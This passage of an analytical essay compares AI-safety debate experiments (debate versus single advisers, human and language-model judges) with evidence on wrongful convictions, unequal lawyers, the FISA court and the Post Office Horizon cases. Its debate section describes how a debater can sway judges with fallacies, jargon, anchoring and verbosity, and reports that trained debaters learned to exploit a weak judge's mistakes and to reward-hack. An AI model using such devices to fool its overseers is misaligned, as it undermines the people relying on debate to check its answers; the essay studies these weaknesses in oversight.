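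Since the lone adviser was wrong about half the time, consultancy as a whole corrected 42 per cent of mainstream judges who began wrong, about the same as debate. Debate did better overall because fewer judges who began right switched to a wrong answer. This is a little disappointing for anyone who hopes that opposed argument will correct mistaken judges.

Debate corrected wrong answers much more often than it changed right answers to wrong ones, which is evidence of sensitivity. The difference remained among judges who were initially more than 70 per cent confident. In that group, debate corrected 33 per cent of wrong answers and changed 13 per cent of right answers to wrong ones, so greater confidence among judges who began right is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, two-thirds of the confident judges who began wrong remained wrong after the debate.

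The judges' confidence remained a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and always giving 50 per cent confidence would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate, scoring 0.231, and clearly worse after consultancy, scoring 0.335.

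### How good a single adviser has to be

Debate's advantage over consultancy depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. Across both groups of judges, advisers arguing for the right answer raised accuracy from 62 to 84 per cent, and advisers arguing for the wrong answer lowered it from 61 to 37 per cent. These effects nearly cancelled out because the two kinds of adviser were about equally common.

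If judges reacted in the same way to a better adviser, one who argued for the right answer 70 per cent of the time would bring them to about 70 per cent accuracy, the same as debate. They might do even better, because people who know an adviser is usually right can trust him more.

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied the more ordinary situation in which people know that an AI system is usually but not always right. The simple procedures they tested did not help overall, though showing people arguments for both answers did help when the system was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the question online became more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong.

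The closest courtroom equivalent of consultancy is a trial in which only one side has a lawyer. A German presiding judge or an examining magistrate is supposed to look for evidence on both sides, while a consultant argues for the answer the experimenter assigned. These experiments therefore support hearing both parties over hearing only one, but they do not compare adversarial procedure with a competent neutral inquiry.

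### A group that started below chance

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and chose again. For example, one true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement paired with it was that the government paid for exploratory research into such flights and then gave up. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of at most 100 words. About half the judges in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft.

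Judges who read a debate and decided alone improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. Judges who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The first of these figures is oddly low, since guessing between the two options would give 50 per cent. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, about 46 would have been right. More than half of the 16-point gain could therefore come from judges abandoning unusually bad first answers, without learning which answer was true. Coin tosses would also produce 53 or more right answers about 9 per cent of the time.

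Other groups judged statements from the same collection and started close to 50 per cent, which suggests that this group's low start was mostly bad luck. A less likely explanation, though more favorable to debate, is that the researchers made the false statements plausible enough to mislead the judges, and the debate overcame a real bias.

The other groups provide better evidence that debate helped. Some judges read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with other people or with language models, so those answers also measure the effect of the debate. The numbers of judges in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

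| Human judges | Number | Right at first | Right after the debate or adviser | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, deciding alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |

Across all 324 judges who read debates, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Guessing would very rarely do that well, so debate probably helped, though by about 10 points rather than 16, and the judges were still wrong on about two questions in five.

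The evidence that debate helped people more than a single adviser is weaker. A significant gain in one group and no gain in another does not show that the groups differ, particularly when one group started 10 points lower. All the debate judges finished, on average, about 10 points more accurate than the 80 who questioned an adviser, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. The result agrees with the COVID-19 study but adds little to it.

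After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a second question on the same general topic. For instance, a judge who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was carrying passengers or making a test flight. These judges got 58.4 per cent right, compared with 50.6 per cent on their first question, but the difference was not statistically significant. A real effect would matter because a judge who has merely accepted one debater's claim may not be able to use it to answer another question.

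The judges' confidence after a debate helped predict whether they were right. Those who put it at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time. A procedure could therefore accept the confident decisions and send the rest to somebody else, though this would leave many cases undecided. Judges who were less sure before the debate seemed to gain slightly more from it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

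Neither this experiment nor the COVID-19 one included a group of judges who only read the evidence. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers could have given some judges the debaters' sources and eleven minutes to read them. Without such a group, we cannot tell whether the judges gained from hearing the claims tested or from receiving some relevant facts.

### Language models as biased judges

Researchers often use weaker language models as judges because they are cheap and can decide thousands of debates. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o did about as well as people or better. Rahman and colleagues gave it descriptions matching their human judges, including age, politics and views on vaccines. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters also knew the description. The human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o without a description was right 69.8 per cent of the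 time.

Carro and colleagues had less success. When judges were not assigned a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, so it would have done far better to keep its first answers.

One possible reason is that the larger models could already answer many of the questions correctly. A debate then adds little new information, and it includes an able argument for the wrong answer. A reader who knew nothing about supersonic aircraft would be less likely to start with a correct answer that the debate could change.

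To imitate biased judges, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent when it held a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when it held a false one. The changes were small but went in opposite directions, like those that Lord and his colleagues reported in students who read mixed evidence about the death penalty. A single adviser had the reverse effect, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent for judges with true beliefs and raising it from 11 to 21 per cent for judges with false beliefs.

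Other models did not always follow this pattern. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent after debates, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent.

These results are hard to apply to prejudiced people. Each model had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to abandon it if the debate gave good enough reasons. A model that kept the false view may only have been playing the assigned role. Someone who really believes that no supersonic aircraft exists can learn otherwise from a debate, but the same debate may give little new information to a model whose training already covered Concorde.

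### Voting and talking it over

Carro and colleagues also combined their human judges' answers into group votes. Majority votes were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debates and 62.5 per cent after them. Votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both started below chance, so part of each gain again only brought the votes up to chance.

The final figures are roughly what we would expect from judges who make mostly independent errors. If three judges err independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 35.2 per cent. Voting therefore helps after a debate has brought the judges above 50 per cent accuracy, but may do harm if the debate has failed to do so.

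Discussing the debate in groups of two to four people, for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, barely changed people's accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. The card puzzles were very different, because one person who had the answer could demonstrate it to the rest of the group. If nobody in a group knows whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, they cannot work it out by talking. In the groups with two language models, people's accuracy rose by about 3 points, which could be chance.

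When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus through discussion, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Accuracy fell most in groups where most judges started with a true belief, from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. Votes by independent judges were more accurate than forced agreement.

Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, even when they were right. In groups of seven copies of the same model, 16.5 per cent of minority judges with true beliefs gave up a correct answer, while only 8.6 per cent of those with false beliefs adopted one. In groups of seven that mixed models and personal descriptions, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed groups from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The researchers changed the models and the descriptions together, so we cannot tell which made the difference.

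Increasing the groups from three judges to seven did not reliably improve final accuracy. This is what the earlier arithmetic about juries with correlated errors would suggest for copies of one model.

### Fallacies and jargon in a detective story

The debaters in these experiments argued for assigned answers, but nobody told them to exploit a particular weakness in the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one debater does. They took four short detective stories with known culprits and had language models debate whether the culprit or an innocent suspect was guilty. Both debaters had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

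- Anchoring gave undue prominence to information that the judge had already met.
- Fallacies included false dilemmas, hasty generalisations and misstatements of the opponent's case.
- Jargon made the argument sound legal or technical without adding substance.
- Verbosity made the argument longer.

Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for being right. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If 65 per cent of judges would have named the culprit after an ordinary debate, rewriting the case against the culprit would raise this to roughly 74 per cent, and rewriting the opposing case would lower it to roughly 56 per cent.

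The four kinds of rewriting had estimated effects between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. We therefore cannot say whether each one works, or whether jargon works better than fallacies. The long version also contained an extra supporting reason, so judges who preferred it may have been responding partly to its content.

Before using a rewritten debate, the researchers showed it to six language models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore probably overestimate the effect of ordinary jargon or long-windedness on a judge. They may be a better guide to what a debater could achieve by rehearsing on model judges and keeping what worked, which is roughly what training a debater to win involves.

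The design also weakened the opponent, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not reply to the new version. A debater can normally point out the third possibility in a false dilemma or translate needless jargon. The chance to make such replies is the main thing debate is supposed to provide. The experiment shows that judges remain vulnerable to manipulation that nobody has answered, but it may overstate how vulnerable they are in a live debate.

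The researchers also did not rewrite both sides at once. If two equally skilled debaters used the same devices, the effects might cancel out, as they do in the example of two equally skilled lawyers for Adams and the prosecution. But they would not cancel out if a device worked better for false claims than for true ones. This may well be the case with fallacies, since a debater who has a good argument for the right answer has less need of them.

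### Training debaters to win

Debaters trained by reward can discover such devices. In 2026 L. Wells and colleagues trained models to debate mathematics problems before a weaker model acting as judge. According to Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another 2026 experiment, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. They compared debate with standard training on feedback from an AI system, so debate can apparently make a judge harder to exploit than the same judge would be alone. But when the judge stays the same throughout training, the debaters have thousands of attempts to find the arguments it gets wrong.

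## What court records show about errors and unequal lawyers

In debate experiments, the researchers know the correct answer, but in criminal cases the verdict is usually the only record of whether the defendant was guilty. Conviction rates do not show how often verdicts are right. If eighty of a hundred defendants are guilty and juries convict eighty people, the juries may have made no mistakes, or they may have convicted all twenty innocent defendants and acquitted twenty guilty ones.

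Researchers have tried to work around this by asking a second person for a verdict on the same trial, or by studying convictions that later evidence overturned. They have also compared similar defendants who happened to get different lawyers. These comparisons can show that mistakes occurred even when nobody knows who was guilty.

### Two verdicts on one trial

In the 1950s, Kalven and Zeisel asked American trial judges how they would have decided their jury trials, and collected answers on 3,576 trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 felony trials held in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. The later survey asked judges for their verdicts before the jury announced its own. The table counts half of the hung juries, which could not agree on a verdict, as convictions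 and half as acquittals.

| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of the earlier trials and 75 per cent of the later ones. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient, perhaps because jurors require more proof. In the later study, among cases where the judge rated the evidence as neither weak nor strong, the judge would have convicted in 35 cases where the jury acquitted, and acquitted in only 10 where the jury convicted. Using the jurors' ratings instead gave almost the same result.

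A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of them was wrong about what happened. Both may think Adams probably went too far, but differ about whether "probably" is enough. Kalven and Zeisel also suggested that jurors are freer to act on values outside the law when the evidence is close. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) later re-examined that idea.

Agreement between judge and jury ranged from 64 per cent in Washington to 89 per cent in Phoenix, but this does not show that Phoenix had better juries. As Eisenberg and colleagues point out, if local juries have a reputation for acquitting, that affects which cases lawyers settle and which they take to trial, so the cases tried may differ from place to place. The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical and had no effect on the defendants.

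### How two deciders can be wrong together

A judge and a jury who both convict most defendants will often agree by chance. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, leaves out hung juries and finds that judge and jury agreed in 77 per cent of cases in the later study. If each had convicted the same share of defendants as it actually did, but chosen them independently, they would still have agreed in 62 per cent of cases.

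Spencer then estimates accuracy from agreement. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For this to equal 77 per cent, *p* must be about 87 per cent. (A *p* of 13 per cent would also fit, because judge and jury would usually be wrong together, but Spencer uses the higher figure.) The same calculation gives 89 per cent for the trials of the 1950s.

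He treats these figures as upper limits, assuming that trial judges are at least as accurate as juries and that the two don't tend to err in different cases. If judges were 10 percentage points more accurate than juries, the 87 per cent figure would fall to 82 per cent.

Shared mistakes can lower the jury's accuracy further. Suppose that in ten of a hundred trials a sincere eyewitness identifies the wrong man and both judge and jury believe the witness. In the other ninety, each is right 85 per cent of the time and they err independently, so they agree in about 67. Total agreement is then 77 per cent, as in the real study, but the jury is right in only 76 or 77 trials instead of 87. The ten trials that both got wrong count as agreement, so they make the jury look more accurate than it is.

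A second jury may not help if it hears the same faulty evidence. *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (Levy, 2026) reprints parts of the latest report from the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of people convicted and later officially cleared. It describes the case of Subramanyam Vedam, whom two Pennsylvania juries convicted of murdering a friend, one in 1983 and the other in 1988. He spent more than forty years in prison. His lawyers eventually found mistakes in the state expert's analysis of the bullet wounds and evidence that discredited a key witness, and he was exonerated in 2025.

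Agreement between judge and jury is an equally poor test of whether unequal lawyers affect verdicts. Kalven and Zeisel considered unequal counsel only a minor reason why judge and jury disagreed. But both had heard the same lawyers, so if a prosecutor misled both, they would have agreed.

Spencer also tried to separate wrongful convictions from wrongful acquittals, using the ratings of the strength of the evidence. In his preferred models, a little over 70 per cent of defendants should have been convicted. In one of these models, juries convicted 25 per cent of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14 per cent of the guilty. That is about seven wrongful convictions and ten wrongful acquittals in every hundred trials, and about one conviction in ten was wrong. Trial judges would have acquitted hardly any guilty defendants but convicted more of the innocent than juries did.

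These estimates are much less secure than the agreement rates. Nobody observed who was guilty, so the model estimates guilt from patterns in the verdicts and ratings. It doesn't account for strong evidence that misleads both deciders. And if both acquit because the evidence is thin, the model may classify a guilty defendant as innocent. With only 290 trials, the 25 per cent figure has a standard error of 7 percentage points even if all the assumptions hold.

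### Convictions that somebody keeps checking

Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027 per cent. He divided a figure for known exonerations, almost all in murder and rape cases, by the number of all felony convictions, including those for burglary and tax evasion. This assumes that every conviction nobody has re-examined was correct.

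Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, studied death sentences because prisoners on death row nearly always have lawyers and courts review their cases repeatedly. Death sentences made up less than a tenth of 1 per cent of American prison sentences but about 12 per cent of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Once a court reduces a death sentence to life imprisonment, most of the legal help and review stops. Gross and colleagues found that exonerations were then only about an eighth as frequent.

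Counting exonerations gives too low a figure, because many prisoners leave death row before anyone has finished checking their cases. Gross and colleagues corrected for this with survival analysis, a method from medical research. Suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death. Over the first ten years the authorities exonerate 20, and at the end of the decade courts reduce the sentences of another 480. Over the next ten years the authorities exonerate 10 of the remaining 500. A simple count gives 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent. But someone who stayed on death row throughout had a 2 per cent chance of exoneration in each decade, or nearly 4 per cent in all. The method assumes that the 480 would have had the same chance if they had stayed.

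American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004. Of these, 117 (1.6 per cent) were exonerated through proceedings begun by the end of 2004. Gross and colleagues estimate that 4.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 5.2) would have been exonerated if everyone had remained under threat of execution for about 21 years.

The people who left death row were probably not typical. Officials who doubt a prisoner's guilt often prefer to reduce his sentence, so prisoners resentenced to life may be more likely to be innocent, and executed prisoners less likely. As a check, Gross and colleagues assumed that no executed prisoner would ever have been cleared and that resentenced prisoners would have been cleared at twice the average rate. This gave 4.4 per cent, close to the original estimate.

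They also had to treat exoneration as a sign of innocence. If one in ten exonerated prisoners was guilty, the estimate falls to 3.7 per cent. But some innocent prisoners remain on death row for decades without being cleared. Gross and colleagues think this second error is larger, so they regard 4.1 per cent as conservative.

I find this the most convincing estimate of a wrongful conviction rate, but it covers a small and unusual group. Police and prosecutors may pursue a murder case on evidence so weak that they would drop a burglary case, so the rate for other crimes could be lower. It could also be higher, because few people check those convictions. Jurors with lingering doubts about guilt tend to choose life imprisonment over death, so Gross and colleagues expect more innocent people among those convicted of capital murder but not sentenced to death. A study of prisoners also cannot count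 guilty defendants whom juries acquitted.

### What the lists of exonerations contain

The National Registry of Exonerations had recorded 3,646 exonerations from 1989 to the end of 2024, according to Davis Vanguard's *Annual Report Reveals Trends in Exonerations, Misconduct, and Racial Disparities*. By April 2026 it had added 97 for 2025, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. In 31 of the 97 cases no crime had occurred, for example because an accident or a suicide had looked like murder.

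The number of exonerations depends heavily on who is looking for wrongful convictions. According to Levy, 105 of the exonerations in 2022 were for drug crimes, and 99 of those came from Cook County, Illinois, where a Chicago police sergeant and other officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) shows that all 15 of Pennsylvania's exonerations in 2024 came from Philadelphia, where a unit of prosecutors who review old convictions was involved in eight of them. Courts in the rest of the state have probably convicted innocent people too.

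Forensic Magazine's *Report Records Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024* lists factors that contributed to the wrongful convictions in the 147 cases then known. Perjury or false accusation appeared in 72 per cent, official misconduct in 71 per cent and inadequate legal defence in 33 per cent, with many cases involving more than one factor. The figure for inadequate defence is probably too low, because a lawyer who never looked for a witness leaves no record of what the witness would have said. Even an accurate figure would not show how much an inadequate defence raises the risk of wrongful conviction, because nobody has counted how many correctly convicted defendants also had one.

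Some of the misconduct consists of hiding evidence from the other side. Davis Vanguard's *More Than 600 Death Penalty Cases Overturned because of Prosecutorial Misconduct* (2026) reports that the Death Penalty Information Center counted more than 200 capital convictions or sentences that courts reversed because prosecutors failed to disclose favourable evidence. Not all those defendants were innocent, but in each case the defence lacked facts that Milgrom and Roberts's theorem assumes both parties have.

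### Invalid testimony that nobody challenged

DNA exonerations come closest to ground truth, and some have a full trial transcript. Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, identified 156 people later cleared by DNA whose trials had included forensic testimony for the prosecution, and obtained transcripts for 137 of them. In 82 of these trials, or 60 per cent, a prosecution analyst drew conclusions that misstated the scientific data or had no data behind them. This testimony came from 72 analysts in 25 states, so a few rogue experts cannot explain the errors.

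Much of it concerned blood groups, which many people secrete in other body fluids. Suppose a rape victim has blood group A and a swab from her body shows only group A. Her own fluids may have hidden the attacker's group, so he could belong to any group. If an analyst tells the jury that the attacker is among the 40 per cent of men with group A, and the defendant also has group A, the jury will wrongly take this as evidence against the defendant.

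Garrett and Neufeld found that defence lawyers seldom questioned analysts about the invalid claims and seldom called experts of their own. When they did object, judges rarely acted. In laboratory work on cross-examination, jurors heard the flaws explained and still could not weigh them, but for most of these defendants nobody challenged the claims at all. The lawyer could have asked whether a man of another blood group could also have left the material on the swab, and many jurors would have understood an honest answer.

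The 137 trials are not a fair sample of all trials. DNA can clear people mainly where an attacker left biological traces, as in many rapes. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, estimates that such evidence exists in fewer than 10 per cent of criminal cases, according to Davis Vanguard's *DNA Testing Leads to over 600 Exonerations, but Barriers Still Exist* (2026). Garrett and Neufeld also had no comparison group of correctly convicted defendants. Analysts may have given invalid testimony just as often against guilty people, in which case it contributed to correct verdicts for bad reasons.

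### When chance chooses the lawyer

Comparing the results of good and bad lawyers is usually misleading, because their clients differ too. A defendant who can afford a famous lawyer may also have respectable witnesses and face a weaker case. But if something unrelated to the case decides who gets which lawyer, these differences even out over many defendants, and any large gap in results must come from the lawyers.

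Philadelphia used a rotation of this kind for murder defendants who could not afford counsel. About one in five got a salaried public defender, and the others got court-appointed private lawyers. James Anderson and Paul Heaton (2012) compared the two groups in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* Public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19 per cent, the chance of a life sentence by 62 per cent and the expected time in prison by 24 per cent. The number of charges on which defendants were found guilty did not differ between the groups, so much of the benefit may have been conviction for a less serious crime than murder.

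A gap like this implies a minimum number of mistakes. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants with appointed lawyers are convicted of murder. A 19 per cent reduction would mean about 57 convictions per 100 clients of public defenders. Because the rotation ignored the facts of the cases, each hundred should contain about the same number of real murderers. If that number is 70, at least thirteen of the public defenders' clients escaped a deserved murder conviction. If it is 57, at least thirteen of the defendants with appointed lawyers were wrongly convicted of murder. Any other number also gives at least thirteen mistakes across the two groups, an average of at least 6.5 per hundred defendants.

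This is only a minimum, because mistakes that both kinds of lawyer fail to prevent do not affect the gap. It covers guilty pleas as well as trials, so it measures how the whole system deals with murder charges, not just how juries decide. Still, it doesn't depend on any estimate of guilt or on whether judge and jury would have agreed.

The records cannot show whether the public defenders' results or the appointed lawyers' were closer to the truth. Anderson and Heaton found that the appointed lawyers had fewer resources, worse incentives and less contact with colleagues, and suggested that they prepared less as a result. If so, the public defenders probably brought out evidence that the appointed lawyers missed. But a well-prepared lawyer can also get a guilty client convicted of less than the client actually did.

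All the defendants in Philadelphia were poor, and public money paid for both kinds of lawyer, whereas Langbein's objection about wealth usually brings to mind a rich defendant and a poor one. Paying for a lawyer is therefore not enough to make the sides equal. How the lawyer is paid and who helps him also matter.

Results can also differ between lawyers in the same office. In *The Luck of the Draw*, David Abrams and Albert Yoon (2007) studied public defenders in Las Vegas, whose office assigned them felony cases at random. Clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience got prison terms 17 per cent shorter, on average, than clients of a lawyer in the first year. Practice may explain this, or the weaker lawyers may have left before their tenth year, but the effect on the client is the same either way. This result is weaker evidence about reliability than the murder convictions in Philadelphia,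 because prison terms can vary a good deal between two correct convictions.

### Most convictions involve no trial

When Gross and colleagues wrote in 2014, about 95 per cent of American felony convictions came from negotiated guilty pleas, entered at routine hearings where no one presented evidence. John Gramlich (2023), in the Pew Research Center's *Fewer than 1% of federal criminal defendants were acquitted in 2022*, reports that 89.5 per cent of federal defendants pleaded guilty in 2022, 8.2 per cent had their cases dismissed and only 2.3 per cent went to trial. In most cases, then, the two sides never argue about the facts before a judge or jury, so the quality of trial procedure does not directly affect those cases.

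Trials can indirectly affect cases that end in guilty pleas, because the likely result of a trial influences the bargain. An innocent person with a one-in-four chance of conviction and a twenty-year sentence if convicted faces an average of five years in prison, so a prosecutor's offer of two years may look sensible. The more often trials convict innocent people, the more reason innocent people have to plead guilty, and studies of trial accuracy don't include the cases of those who do.

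Laboratory tests exposed many false guilty pleas in Harris County, Texas. People charged with drug possession had pleaded guilty before the laboratory tested what the police found on them, and the tests later found no illegal drugs. According to Levy, courts cleared nearly 140 defendants over four years. These false pleas were unusually easy to verify because the laboratory tested the substance even after the conviction, whereas a false plea to assault normally leaves nothing to test.

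Sometimes expert evidence is contested only after the defendant has pleaded guilty. Patience Frazier pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada after prosecutors charged her with taking drugs to induce an abortion. In 2021 a different judge threw out the conviction after hearing testimony that nobody could tell whether there had been signs of life after birth. An addiction specialist also said that no evidence linked her behavior to a stillbirth. The Registry lists inadequate legal defence among the causes of her conviction.

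Of the more than 300 people whom the Innocence Project counted as cleared by DNA, 11 per cent had pleaded guilty, although pleas produce 95 per cent of convictions. This difference does not show that pleas are less likely than trials to convict innocent people. Some states restrict DNA testing after a guilty plea, as Davis Vanguard notes, and someone with a short sentence may be free before anyone could reopen the case. DNA exonerations also come mostly from serious crimes, which are more likely to go to trial.

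### Why the lists cannot rank countries

Maastricht University's *EUREX* describes a registry of European cases since 1970 in which someone was convicted by final judgment and later officially cleared. The registry contains far fewer cases than the American one, and most of the countries it covers use some form of inquisitorial procedure. The smaller number might mean that inquisitorial courts convict fewer innocent people.

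The comparison fails because a list of exonerations includes only the mistakes that somebody found. Suppose two countries each convict 100,000 people. The first convicts 1,000 innocent people and later clears one in ten, so its list has 100 names. The second convicts 4,000 but clears only one in a hundred, so its list has 40 names even though it made four times as many mistakes.

Countries probably discover wrongful convictions at different rates. In 2024, innocence organizations or prosecutors' review units took part in 63 per cent of American exonerations, and a country without such bodies will find fewer mistakes. Long sentences give American prisoners decades to look for new evidence. The rules for reopening a case and keeping old evidence also vary.

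What counts as a wrongful conviction may also differ between systems. Many continental systems allow a first appeal that hears the facts again. If a German appeal court corrects a trial court's mistake, the mistake never becomes part of a final judgment, so the European registry does not record it. An American appeal court generally does not reconsider a jury's findings of fact, so the same mistake may stand until new evidence appears. Correcting mistakes on appeal could be a real advantage of the German system, but it would come from the second hearing, not from who questioned the witnesses at the first.

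## Legal cases in which one side was missing or could not see the evidence

Lists of exonerations show that courts convict innocent people, but seldom show where opposed argument should have caught the mistake. Official inquiries and long judgments can show this in individual cases. In an American case, the judges heard only the government. In a British case, the defendants' lawyers could not see the crucial records. In a French case, an investigating judge formed a mistaken theory and several other judges approved it.

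### A court that hears only the government

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether the American government may monitor people it suspects of working for a foreign power. The suspect cannot take part, because he would stop using his phone if he knew he might be monitored. Judges also hear only the government's side when they issue ordinary search warrants. A defendant can usually challenge an ordinary warrant once he faces charges, but most surveillance targets never learn that a warrant existed.

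In October 2016 the court let the FBI monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and renewed the permission three times in 2017. Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, later reviewed all four applications. His staff examined more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses (DOJ OIG, 2019). National Review reports that he found "at least 17 significant errors or omissions", but no evidence that the FBI had opened its investigation for political reasons.

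Some of the worst faults were omissions. The applications cited Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as evidence against him, but did not mention that he had told another American agency about such contacts. According to The Washington Times (2019), an FBI lawyer doctored evidence to get the warrant renewed in 2017. He altered an email about Page's relationship with the other agency to say that Page was not a source.

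The main failure was therefore that evidence did not reach the judges. The evidence that would have helped Page was in the files of the government, the only party before the court. Some of it did not reach even the government's lawyers, because the FBI team had not told Justice Department officials about it. The kind of suspicion in Milgrom's model would have helped the judges little, because they could not tell that anything was missing.

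*OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020), from New York University's Reiss Center, describes the FBI's internal Woods Procedures as a safeguard in the absence of a traditional adversarial process. An agent must keep a file with support for every factual statement in an application. To support a statement that a suspect travelled on a certain date, for example, the file should contain something like a plane ticket. This check can catch an unsupported statement, as a cross-examiner might, but not a true statement that misleads because of what the agent left out.

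The FBI often failed to carry out even this check. In March 2020 Horowitz reported on 29 other applications concerning Americans. Four of the files were missing, and the other 25 applications all contained errors or inadequately supported facts (Gordon, 2020). The FBI did not know whether three of the missing files had ever existed, according to WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications*. *Justice Department IG Releases Audit of FISA Procedures* (Klehm and Kurup, 2021) reports that the full audit in 2021 found more than 400 breaches of the procedures in the same 29 applications, an average of about 14 each. But officials told the court that many of these were typos or similarly small mistakes, according to press coverage collected by the Department of Justice.

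The audit also counted at least 183 missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 applications, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds 'significant lapse' in how FBI follows important FISA evidence*. That is under 3 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in the sample of 29. If the true rate were 3 per cent or less, only about one random sample in a hundred would have four missing files. Either the 29 applications were not typical, or the larger count missed some files because it relied on the FBI's own inventory. Neither figure measures how many warrants the court would have refused if it had known everything the FBI knew.

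Horowitz was an official with access to the files, not Page's advocate, so his success supports letting somebody outside the FBI see them, whether or not that person takes a side. His own report had no opposing side either. *The Inspector General Report on Carter Page Fails to Meet the Standard* (2019), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, agreed that the applications contained significant errors but argued that the report made the same kinds of errors.

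### Advisers who see what the judge sees

In 2015 Congress provided for outside advisers (amici curiae), mainly for applications that raise a new or important legal question. An adviser can argue for privacy and civil liberties but does not represent the target. In a letter published by the Brennan Center (2025), a coalition of campaigning groups called the advisers a valuable improvement and asked Congress to give them better access to information.

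Elizabeth Goitein, a lawyer who campaigns for limits on surveillance, told Congress in January 2026 that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases. She said a 2024 law made this worse by limiting the issues advisers may address and favoring former government employees for the position (Goitein, 2026). In June 2026, the privacy organization EPIC was still asking Congress to strengthen the advisers' role (EPIC, 2026).

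That request had become part of a dispute over Section 702, a power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, which the Page applications did not use. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reports that the court had approved surveillance under Section 702 until March 2027. But Congress had still not renewed the law as of mid-June, according to Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026).

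An adviser who had read only the application would probably have done little for Page, because he would have seen only what the judge saw. He might have asked the right question, whether any other agency knew Page, but the answer would have come from the FBI. Like Mr. Right in Block's experiment, an adviser needs a clue to what the other side is hiding, and he is much more likely to find one if he can see the underlying files.

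### Lawyers without the fault records

From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches. When Horizon made it appear that money was missing, the Post Office required them to repay it and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted in such cases.

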